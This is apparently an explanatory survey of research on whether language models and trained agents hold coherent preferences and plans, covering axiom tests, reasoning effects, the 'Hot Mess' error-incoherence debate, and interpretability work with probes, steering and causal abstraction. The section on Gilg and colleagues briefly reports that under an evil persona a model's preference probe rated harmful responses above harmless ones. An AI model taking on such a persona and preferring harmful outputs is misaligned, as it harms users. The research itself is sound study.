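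A model that preferred an outcome but did nothing extra to bring it about would be means-ends incoherent only if further conditions held. It would have to believe that the sponsor would pay, which it might doubt, since the competition was fictional. The models produced lower-quality work when the outcome was harmful, which shows that they didn't simply ignore the promises. But Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that training had probably taught the models to reject, so the drop may be a trained reaction to harmful content. The model would also have to believe that winning required more effort. And training may have taught it to do a task equally well whoever benefits, as we would expect of a good translator.

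The most basic explanation is that the preferred outcome was never one of the model's ends. Someone can prefer that a stranger's cat recover from an illness without intending to do anything about it. Similarly, if a model that ranks saving 60 people above saving one is only judging which outcome is better, its ranking can be perfectly coherent even though it has no goal of saving anyone. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices alone do not show that a preference will motivate a model in other settings.

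Katarina Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Advising someone where to donate is close to stating a preference, whereas writing a better grant abstract so that a sponsor will donate requires the model to treat the quality of its writing as a means to that end.

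## Does writing out its reasoning make a model more coherent?

Writing out its reasoning usually makes a model's choices more coherent, at least by von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and by the ladder test of slightly improved options. But a model can work out the right choice in writing and then make a different one. Its errors also tend to vary more between attempts on questions where it reasons longest.

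### Norms in the text and norms in the weights

A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write intermediate steps before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can use the text as a notepad. A rationality constraint can be in the weights, in the written steps, in both or in neither.

Suppose a shopping model has picked a £14 kettle over a £10 one and an £18 kettle over the £14 one. In the same conversation, it must now choose between the £10 and £18 kettles. It might write that its preferences should be transitive and pick the £18 kettle for that reason, when it would have picked the £10 one without writing this. This is a candidate for explicit representation, since the model states the rule and uses that statement to choose. A second model might make all three choices from a stable internal score and never mention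 transitivity, which would be a candidate for tacit knowledge. A third might write the same sentence as the first but still pick the £10 kettle.

### The four axioms with reasoning on and off

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several families of language models on all four axioms. The models could answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent":

- Completeness: the model sees each pair in both orders, such as $100 today and $105 tomorrow. It passes if it gives a definite answer that doesn't depend on the order.
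- Transitivity: the model compares every pair from a set of three options. One set consists of telling a lie that saves a life, telling the truth and so causing a death, and staying silent and so causing a death.
- Continuity: the model chooses between a sure $20 and a lottery that pays $30 with probability $p$ and $10 otherwise. As $p$ rises from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, it should switch only once.
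- Independence: a model that prefers $30 to $20 should also prefer a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20, if both lotteries otherwise pay $10.

Models complied with the axioms more often when reasoning was on, across families and sizes. But the prompts for continuity and independence include an instruction to maximise money. A model that calculates correctly will switch at about $p=50\%$, where the lottery pays $0.5\times30+0.5\times10=20$ dollars on average. These two tests therefore partly measure how accurately a model pursues a goal it was given. The continuity test is also lenient. An agent that refused any risk of getting only $10 would violate the axiom but still pass, because it would switch just once, between 95% and 100%.

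The completeness test counts position bias as a violation, although a model can show position bias without having a preferential gap. It also accepts "Indifferent" without checking whether a small bonus would break the tie.

Reasoning may help by giving the model numbers to compare. In the sample texts that Tak and colleagues publish, the models compare sums of money and calculate expected values instead of citing axioms. If the model calculates them correctly, expected values can work like the scores in the six-fruit example. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B, the small model that Tak and colleagues studied most closely, switched from choosing a sure amount to choosing a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value exceeded the sure amount.

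The same model was less sensible about prices. It tended to state lower prices for selling an object than for buying it, the reverse of what people usually do. If it would sell a mug for $10 and buy one for $12, a trader could buy the mug from it, sell it back and gain $2 each time. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may make them less likely to bargain hard. The model only stated these prices, so it might not make the actual trades.

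*Incoherent Values?* also found a benefit from reasoning. These are the pass rates on its test of whether improving an option ever makes a model less likely to choose it:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The smallest model with reasoning beat both larger models without it, so reasoning mattered more than size within this family. However, the researchers also changed the prompt when they turned reasoning on. Reasoning might also raise the pass rate just by making choices more decisive, since a flat rate passes the test.

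### Steering models with emotions

Tak and colleagues also tried to make models choose emotionally. One method was a prompt that told the model to act as if it felt, for example, fear. The other added a vector to the model's internal activations:

$$\tilde h = h+\beta\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert},$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $v$ is a direction that distinguishes emotional from neutral text, and $\beta$ sets the strength. Both methods modestly reduced compliance with the axioms, and stronger steering reduced it more.

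The effects on particular choices were much larger. When the prompt called for fear, Qwen3-4B almost never gambled, whatever the payoffs. When it called for anger, the model gambled even when the sure amount was worth more. Adding a vector shifted the choices more gradually and left them sensitive to the payoffs. Steering can change what a model chooses without making it much less coherent, since a risk-averse agent can satisfy all four axioms.

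Reasoning made models more responsive to emotional steering. In one example, Qwen3-4B had to choose between saving one life for certain and an action with a 25% chance of saving five lives and a 75% chance of saving three. The second option always saves at least two more lives. Under the fear prompt, the model correctly calculated that the second option saves 3.5 lives on average and wrote that it was probably correct. It then chose the first option because it interpreted the prompt as requiring a frightened person's answer. The model was following its instructions, so this may not be a failure to apply a norm. But calculating correctly didn't keep it from choosing the worse option when the prompt gave it a different aim.

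### Dividing error into bias and variance

A model can also be inconsistent by giving different answers to the same question. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models make the same mistake each time or a different one. They put each question to a model at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts. Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how widely its answers spread around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

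$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i\left(\text{bias}_i^2+\text{variance}_i\right)},$$

where $i$ runs over the questions.

The researchers used several formulas for error, with similar results. The easiest to work through is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones (1 for the right option and 0 for the others). If a model just names an option, that option counts as having probability 1. Suppose the right answer is A:

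| The model's answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A 50%, B 25%, C 25% | 1 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 62.5% |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

In the second row, the average answer puts 0.5 too little on A and 0.25 too much on each of B and C, so the squared bias is $0.5^2+0.25^2+0.25^2=0.375$. Half the answers have a squared error of 0 and half have 2, so the average squared error is 1. The variance is the remainder, $1-0.375=0.625$.

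Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. Averaging five answers would reduce the variance in the second row to 0.125 and its share of the error to 25%. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging reduced the variance of OpenAI's o4-mini in this way on difficult science questions.

The axioms of rational choice don't forbid a model from varying its answers between attempts. A model can also violate the axioms without any such variance, for example by repeating the same preference cycle on every attempt.

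### Reasoning length, difficulty and size

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned longer. Since models usually reason longer on harder questions, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median were about as accurate as the others, but their errors were more incoherent. The same was true of software repairs that took more actions.

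But when the researchers raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be more a sign of inconsistency than a cause. A model undecided between two answers may go back and forth for longer before it picks one.

Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty. On easy questions, their errors were also less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but larger Llama 3 models were not more incoherent than smaller ones on the hardest questions.

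In a more controlled experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the transformers grew from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, bias fell much faster than variance. They suggest that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

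### Criticism of the measure

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently rather than by pursuing a stable goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that their measure of incoherence has little to do with the ordinary sense of the word. By that measure, a rock is perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is rarely wrong, but it counts as almost entirely incoherent because nearly all of its error comes from variance.

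The table illustrates the problem, because the most accurate model has the highest score. If a model gives one particular wrong answer with probability $q$ and is otherwise right, its error is $2q$ and its variance is $2q(1-q)$. The share of error from variance is then $1-q$, which approaches 100% as the errors disappear. This doesn't explain the higher scores on harder questions, since a larger $q$ would lower the score.

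Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that we would be in a much better position if a system's bias were tiny. He expects measured relationships between kinds of error to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. But those relationships come mostly from tasks with a correct answer, where the researchers think the training objective matched what developers wanted. They acknowledge that bias could dominate if developers chose a training objective badly.

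Other critics questioned what the measure counts and what causes the pattern:

- A commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that randomising is sometimes optimal. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the best strategy is to play each move a third of the time, but the measure would treat this variation as inconsistency.
- *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that long arguments can make more of the possible answers look plausible than short ones can. The difference between long and short attempts might then reflect the questions and not the models.
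- *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and different fixes.

One of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. The researcher proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence".

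### Calculating one choice and making another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested whether a model acts on a rule that it has just worked through in writing. The model repeatedly presses one of several buttons, each of which pays a random amount with an unknown average. Pressing the best button so far is tempting, but an untried one might pay more. The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, balances these considerations by giving each button a score. In a common version, the score is

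$$\bar x_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}},$$

where $\bar x_a$ is the average payment from button $a$ so far, $n_a$ is how often the model has pressed it, and $t$ is the total number of presses. Suppose that in 10 presses, red has paid an average of 0.6 over eight and green an average of 0.4 over two. Red scores about 1.4 and green about 1.9, so the rule picks green. It ranks a button that nobody has pressed above both.

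The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, a Google model from 2024, to write out the rule, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. But when they did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64%).

Schmied and colleagues count these choices separately from correct ones, so they must be cases where an untried button had the highest score. The model mainly had difficulty trying new buttons. When the researchers had it try every button at the start, it performed almost as well as the UCB rule. Whether its earlier choices were means-ends incoherent depends on whether following the rule, or earning the most money, was one of its ends.

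Tak and colleagues' samples include a mismatch in the other direction, where the model's choice was more sensible than its reasoning. Qwen3-8B had to choose between receiving $20 and receiving $30. It reasoned that an AI can't receive money and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30.

A model can also follow the UCB rule without writing out its reasoning. Schmied and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on the rule's choices alone and another on the same kind of choices with written reasoning. Both performed about as well as the rule. Written reasoning mattered much more when they trained by reward. Gemma 2 2B trained this way without written reasoning barely matched the original model with it.

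Reward training can also change how often a model tries new buttons. When the researchers added a bonus for trying each new button, the share of buttons tried rose from 50% to 70%. They conclude that reward training narrows the gap between knowing and doing, but their main experiments directly measure that gap only in Gemma 2 27B, which had not received this training. Gemma 2 is also much less capable than current reasoning models, which may act on their calculations more reliably.

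### Whether the written norm guides the choice

Reasoning models can easily meet Quine's requirement that a system be able to state the rule that guides it. A tester can check his other requirement, that the rule helps cause the behaviour, by editing the written reasoning without changing the weights.

Suppose a model writes that green scores 1.9 and red scores 1.4, then presses green. The tester could swap the two scores before the model chooses. If it now presses red, the written scores influence its choice. If it still presses green, it may have settled on green in some other way or noticed that the scores were wrong. The tester could also delete the sentence about transitivity from the shopping model's reasoning and see whether the model still picks the £18 kettle. Tak and colleagues suggest inserting cues into models' reasoning as a next step.

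Even if the choice follows the text, the model still needs an unstated disposition to apply that text, as the regress of rules implies. A model that presses red after the swap is disposed to press the button with the highest written score. Gemma 2 27B was instructed to act on its scores, but it usually didn't when the highest score belonged to a button it had never tried.

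## What can be learned by looking inside the network?

Researchers can look inside a network to find out whether it represents something like a plan or a utility, and whether changing that representation changes what the network does. They have found such representations, and changed behavior by altering them, for plans in a puzzle-playing agent and for preferences in one language model. It is harder to show that a network implements a particular algorithm, because a flexible enough method of interpreting a network will find almost any algorithm in it.

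### Reading a quantity with a probe

A network's weights stay fixed after training, but its activations, the numbers it computes along the way, are different for each input. Researchers build a probe in four steps:

1. They run the network on many inputs and record the activations at one place, such as the output of a particular layer.
2. They label each input with the quantity they are looking for, such as the utility of the outcome that the input describes.
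3. They fit a small model that predicts the label from the activations. A linear probe predicts $\hat u = w\cdot h+b$, where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ gives each activation a weight, and $b$ is a constant.
4. They test the probe on inputs that they left out of the fitting.

The regression that recovered an ideal observer's beliefs from small transformers was a linear probe.

If a probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in a form that a simple calculation can extract, but the network may never do that calculation. Suppose the table policy from the six-fruit example has one unit per fruit, which switches on when that fruit is on offer. A probe that gives these units the weights 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 will give each fruit's rank perfectly. But the policy contains only 15 separate answers and no scores, so the probe's scores came from the labels used to fit it. The probe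 would fail on a seventh fruit, because fitting it to the first six gives it no useful weight for the new unit.

Testing a probe on new kinds of input is therefore more informative than testing it on more inputs like those it was fitted on. Fitting a second probe to the raw input also helps. If that probe predicts the quantity as well as the first, the network may have done nothing to compute it.

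### Changing the activations

To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers change the activations and see what happens to its behaviour. There are three common methods:

- Steering adds a vector to the activations, often the probe's own weights. Adding $c\,w$ raises the probe's reading by $c\lVert w\rVert^2$, so the reading always goes up when $c$ is positive. The experiment tests whether the behaviour changes too.
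- Patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another.
- Ablation removes a direction, for example by replacing $h$ with $h-\frac{w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$. The probe then gives the same reading for every input.

Steering and ablation can give different results. Pushing a network's activations along a direction may change its behavior even if removing that direction has little effect, because the network carries the same information elsewhere. Researchers also need to steer with random vectors of the same size, because a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a network.

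### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The most detailed evidence of planning in a trained agent comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game from reward over 250 million moves. The agent had a memory and could do three rounds of computation before each move, but its designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure.

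Bush and colleagues guessed that if the agent planned, it would keep track of two things for each square of the 8-by-8 board: the direction from which it would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". The agent's memory has 32 activations per square in each of three layers, so a linear probe that reads one square in one layer and chooses among the five possible answers needs only 160 weights. Probes on these activations did far better than probes on the raw board.

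When the researchers drew the probes' readings on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, the agent started on a short route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the arrows predicted its later moves more accurately with each round of computation.

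They then tried to make the agent follow a worse plan. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for a direction to a single square at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route:

| Route changed | Layer | Vectors from trained probes | Random vectors |
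|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own path | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent's own path | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Agent's own path | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Path of a box | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Path of a box | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Path of a box | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In most rows, success rates varied widely between sets of random vectors. The gap is clearest for boxes in layer 3, where random vectors rarely worked. In every row, the researchers specified only the first step of the long route. The agent worked out the rest and finished the level, which is hard to explain if it had only memorised a response to each position.

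The agent represents its means, in the sense that its activations specify which squares it will cross and which way the boxes will go. It doesn't need to represent the rule of means-ends coherence, that one should take the means to one's ends, and nothing in the experiments suggests that it does. So the agent is a good candidate for tacit knowledge of that rule. It also seems to meet Davies's condition of a common cause, because this type of network applies the same weights at every square. Mohammad Taufeeque and co-authors later analyzed the circuits of a similar Sokoban agent and traced how particular weights extend a path from one square to the next.

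Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it also evaluates its plans by predicting their consequences. Their evidence for this part is weaker, because it is mostly examples of the agent dropping a bad route. They also found supporting evidence by testing versions of the agent saved after every million moves of training, up to 50 million. The agent began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the stage when the probes began to work well.

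The agent's design may have helped it learn to plan, because its memory has the same grid layout as the board. The researchers also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in an agent playing a simplified version of Pac-Man. They say it is an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess programs usually search through possible moves, but the neural network inside Leela Chess Zero can propose a move without any search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether this network considers future moves internally. The network is a transformer that treats each square of the board as a language model treats a token, so researchers can look for information about a future move in the network's representation of the square where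 that move will end.

The experiments used puzzles with one best line of play that would be hard to find without thinking ahead. Patching the activations on the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of its next move. Some of its attention heads, the parts that pass information between squares, moved information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A simple probe also predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The probe's success alone might have reflected patterns visible on the board, but the patching shows that the network uses information stored on those squares.

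*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position. Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles where look-ahead was likely, so their results don't show how often the network uses it in ordinary games.

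The network may also not play the move that its look-ahead favours. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the analyses on what it calls "forgotten" puzzles, to find out whether look-ahead fails in them or works normally but is overridden. The paper concludes that learned priors, roughly the network's habits about which moves tend to be good, can override look-ahead.

This is also relevant to means-ends coherence, because the network uses later moves to find a good first move. The network is a candidate for tacit knowledge because it has shared machinery for passing information between moves. On the forgotten puzzles, it would be a "rogue" case, like the fruit policy whose scores covered every pair except one. A tester might conclude that the network couldn't look ahead if they saw only the bad move, or expect it to play well if they saw only the internal evidence.

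### Planning a rhyme

A language model writes one token at a time, so it could choose the rhyme for the second line of a couplet only when it reaches the last word. It could also choose the rhyme early and write the line to lead up to it. Either method can produce a good couplet.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found evidence of the second method in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had to write the line that followed one ending in "grab it". Before it began the new line, its activations already contained a feature for "rabbit", the word it later ended the line with. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

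*What's the plan?* (2026) divides such planning into two stages. In forward planning, the network forms a representation of the coming word, or of its rhyme, at an earlier position. In backward planning, it uses that representation to choose the words in between. The researchers tested 23 open-weight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters on 1,050 first lines from ten rhyme families. They steered the models' activations and reported evidence of planning, with circuits similar to those in Haiku.

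The words in between matter because steering could change the last word without affecting any plan. Suppose a model writes "She waited in the harbour until night", and steering it towards a rhyme with "say" gives "She waited in the harbour until day". The model might have picked a different word only when it reached the end. If steering instead gives "She watched the ships go sailing from the bay", it has changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a feature as planning for a future word only if it promotes that word and also influences the words leading up to it.

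By this standard, model size seems to matter. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) steered the rhyme features of several models and measured how many tokens the new line shared with the original before they diverged. The baseline was ordinary random sampling, which also produces different lines. Steering changed the intermediate words more than sampling did in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion.

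*Where's the Plan?* (2026) separates two findings. A place in the network has a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can predict the rhyme there much better than elsewhere. It is a "causally active planning site" only if patching in activations from a run with a different rhyme shifts the model's output towards that rhyme. A model could have the first without the second, for example if the rhyme family is easy to read at the end of the first line but the model attends to the first line's last word when it generates the rhyme.

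If the rhyme is the end and the earlier words are the means, the larger models show a narrow form of means-ends coherence. When researchers change the rhyme, the models change the earlier words to fit, much as an agent that passes a devaluation test changes its behavior when its goal changes. Where one mechanism handles many rhymes, this supports attributing tacit knowledge to the models. A small model that chooses its rhyme only at the last word can still produce rhyming lines, but it is closer to mere conformity, because its earlier words fit the rhyme only by luck or through common patterns of text.

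### Utilities in a language model's activations

To look for preferences inside a network, researchers can start with the utility function they fit to the model's choices. *Utility Engineering* trained linear probes to predict these utilities from a model's activations as it read a description of each outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. The paper calls this direct evidence of utility representations, but the probes alone don't show that the models use them. A model could represent what an outcome is about, and a probe could learn that descriptions of poverty relief have high utilities and descriptions of asteroid impacts have low ones.

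Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tested both points. They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, let each model choose which task to do, and fitted utilities to the choices. They then trained a linear probe on 4,000 tasks and tested it on others. The probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, and at 0.83 and 0.87 when they left a whole topic out of the training. Probes on a separate network that encodes the content of text did worse, so the content of the tasks doesn't fully explain the result.

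They also changed the models' preferences while keeping the tasks the same. After an instruction such as "you adore cheese", changes in the probe's reading correlated with changes in the model's choices at about 0.95. Under an evil persona, Gemma's probe rated harmful responses above harmless ones, the reverse of its usual rating. A probe that only detected the topic would not reverse its ratings when the persona changed.

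Steering had a very large effect on Gemma's choices. The researchers added the probe's direction to the activations for one task's text and subtracted it from those for the other's. At the highest strength, about 6% of the activations' typical size, Gemma chose the favoured task about 99% of the time. With the signs reversed, it chose that task about 1% of the time. Random directions had no effect.

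The same experiments show that information can stay readable after the model has stopped using it. Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma a pair of tasks in one order, then replaced its activations at the marker that ends the user's message with activations from the opposite order. Doing this between layers 28 and 34 reversed the model's choice more than half the time. At layer 35 it had almost no effect, although probes could still read the model's preferences well beyond that layer.

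Two results count against the simple explanation that the model compares scores along this one direction. In the first, an ablation experiment, removing the direction left Gemma's choice unchanged in 98% to 99% of pairs. If the direction carried the only copy of the scores, removing it would have made all tasks score the same, and Gemma would have had to choose at random or by position. Surprisingly, removing a random direction changed more choices, which makes the experiment harder to interpret. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model's choice depends on many directions, so it can manage without this one. They also acknowledge that removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to test the idea.

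Second, steering barely affected Qwen. At the layers where the researchers steered, the probe read Qwen's preferences slightly better than Gemma's, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.87 respectively. But steering moved Gemma's choices by 94 percentage points and Qwen's by only 6. Steering Qwen up to 40 times as hard didn't increase the effect much. The Qwen test was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen sends each token through only some of its parts, which may make it harder to steer. Still, if Gilg and colleagues had studied only Qwen and relied on the probe, they could have wrongly concluded that the model was using what the probe read at those layers.

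### The six-fruit test on a utility probe

These experiments bear on transitivity, because a model that compares stable scores can't choose in a cycle. The test from the six-fruit example would check this directly. With six tasks instead of fruits, it would go as follows:

1. Ask the model to choose between all 15 pairs, in both orders, and check that its choices form a ranking.
2. Take the task at the bottom and add a small amount of the probe's direction to its text, wherever it appears.
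3. Repeat the five choices that involve this task. The other ten stay the same, because the altered text doesn't appear in them.
4. Increase the amount gradually and repeat.

If the direction encodes the score, the task should overtake the fifth-ranked task first, then the fourth, and so on. If it beat the third but lost to the fifth, the model's preferences would form a cycle, because the model prefers the third to the fifth. Only six of the $2^5=32$ possible patterns of wins and losses against the other five tasks fit a ranking, so a model that chose at random would stay transitive about 19% of the time.

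Intermediate strengths of the vector are more informative than full strength. At full strength, the model picks the task with the vector added over all the others, so its choices form a ranking whatever the mechanism, even if the vector just makes the model pick any text it is added to. Gilg and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that their vector only increases compliance with the persona prompt, but they don't rule out every explanation based on how much a task stands out.

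Neither *Utility Engineering* nor Gilg and colleagues report running this test. Gilg and colleagues come close, because they steered single tasks as well as pairs, but they report how often the model chose the steered task across many separate pairs, not whether one set of tasks kept a consistent ranking. One of their results suggests that the model doesn't simply subtract one task's score from the other's. If it did, raising one score would have the same effect as lowering the other by the same amount. But when both tasks were harmless, lowering a task's score could stop Gemma from choosing it, while raising the score made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose it. Gilg and colleagues suggest that most of these tasks are already near the top of the scale. Choices can still be transitive if the scale flattens out at the top.

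*Utility Engineering* instead changed a model's preferences through its weights, by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's agreement with the assembly on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The training covered many preferences at once, so we can't tell whether changing a single score would carry over to every choice that involves it.

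Gemma's preferences may reflect tacit knowledge of transitivity, though the ablation result is the main reason to doubt this. Qwen's preferences could come from a similar mechanism that these methods did not detect, or from something less unified. None of the probes looked for a stored statement of the transitivity axiom, so they provide no evidence that either model represents it explicitly.

### Causal abstraction

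Researchers usually use causal abstraction as the standard for claiming that a network implements an algorithm. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can map the network's states to the algorithm's variables so that changing the network has the same effect as making the corresponding change to the algorithm.

Take an algorithm that chooses between two fruits in three steps: find the score of the left fruit, find the score of the right fruit, and pick the higher. To test whether a network implements it, we can swap values between two runs:

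1. Run the algorithm on cherry (4) against date (3). It picks the cherry.
2. Run it on grape (1) against apple (6), and note that the left score is 1.
3. Repeat the first run, but with the left score changed to 1. The algorithm now picks the date, because 3 is more than 1.
4. Do the same in the network. Find the activations that supposedly hold the left score, copy them from the second run into the first, and see whether the network picks the date.

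Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps where the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

The relevant activations are rarely a tidy group of units, so researchers first transform them with an alignment map $\phi$. They swap some of the transformed values and then convert back:

$$h_{\text{new}}=\phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{first}})\ \text{with the left-score values taken from}\ \phi(h_{\text{second}})\big).$$

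Distributed alignment search uses training to find the map that makes the network's answers match the algorithm's. The map is usually linear, which assumes that the network stores each variable along certain directions.

A perfect score on this test can be misleading. A table policy has activations that identify the left fruit. If the right fruit is a date and we swap these activations from "cherry" to "grape", the policy looks up its answer for grape against date and picks the date, as the algorithm does. It passes every such swap because its 15 answers already form a ranking. To distinguish it from the score policy, we need to insert a value that no fruit has, such as 4.5, or change a fruit's score and check whether all choices involving that fruit match the new score.

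### When the mapping does the work

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some limit on the map, the standard is almost empty. For any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, some map makes the algorithm a perfect abstraction of the network, as long as swaps use only values that come from real inputs. The proof needs some further assumptions:

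- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions hold at least approximately for many real networks. In their proof, each input produces its own pattern of activations, so a sufficiently complicated map can label each pattern with the values the algorithm's variables would have for that input. When a tester swaps some of these values, the map can convert the result into a pattern that makes the network give the algorithm's answer, because at least one such pattern always exists. This means the map does all of the algorithm's computation.

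The table, score and axiom policies make the same choices. If they meet the assumptions, each counts as implementing the other two's algorithms under unrestricted causal abstraction, so this test can't distinguish mere conformity from tacit knowledge or explicit representation. A similar problem arises for behaviour, where any policy is optimal under a reward for doing whatever that policy does.

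Unlike the theorem, the experiments covered networks that couldn't do the task. In one task, a language model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With a flexible non-linear map, they reached 100% interchange accuracy even on untrained models with random weights. They could also match the algorithm to the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

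The map could be simpler after more training. The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers did so only later in training, and linear maps came close only for the fully trained model.

### Restricting the mapping

The most common reply is to allow only linear maps. In these experiments, linear maps followed the model's real ability much more closely than flexible ones. But Sutter and colleagues found that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task. Allowing only linear maps can also miss variables that a network uses. For example, researchers have found small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way.

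*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a pre-trained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although some variables take up several dimensions. That makes linear maps a reasonable first choice for language models, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds because researchers have mostly looked with linear tools. Neuroscientists also disagree about using linear maps from brain activity to computer models, which some consider too permissive and others too restrictive.

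Another reply is to require the map to work on new cases. The theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, and finding it could require knowing the right answer for every input. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with different names. This is the same check as adding a seventh fruit. A map that has found the network's own variable for word order should work for any names, but there is no reason to expect this of a map that has memorised particular cases.

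But the new cases have to differ in the right way. The flexible maps did generalise to unseen sentences when the names were familiar, even in models with random weights. A tester therefore has to decide which differences between cases should be irrelevant to the algorithm, and vary those.

A tester can also report how complicated a map must be to reach a given accuracy, and compare this with the result for the same network before training. If a simple map works only after training, the network has probably learned something that makes the variable easy to find. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy is worth. Researchers who used probes debated the same trade-off earlier and never settled it.

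Gilg and colleagues' results show why this choice matters. In Gemma, they found a linear direction that predicts preferences on topics left out of the fitting, and steering along it controls choices, so it does well by both standards. In Qwen, the linear direction predicts preferences but hardly controls choices. A flexible non-linear map might make it possible to control Qwen's choices, but a tester would need to show that the map works on new topics and fails on an untrained copy of Qwen before crediting the model with a utility function.
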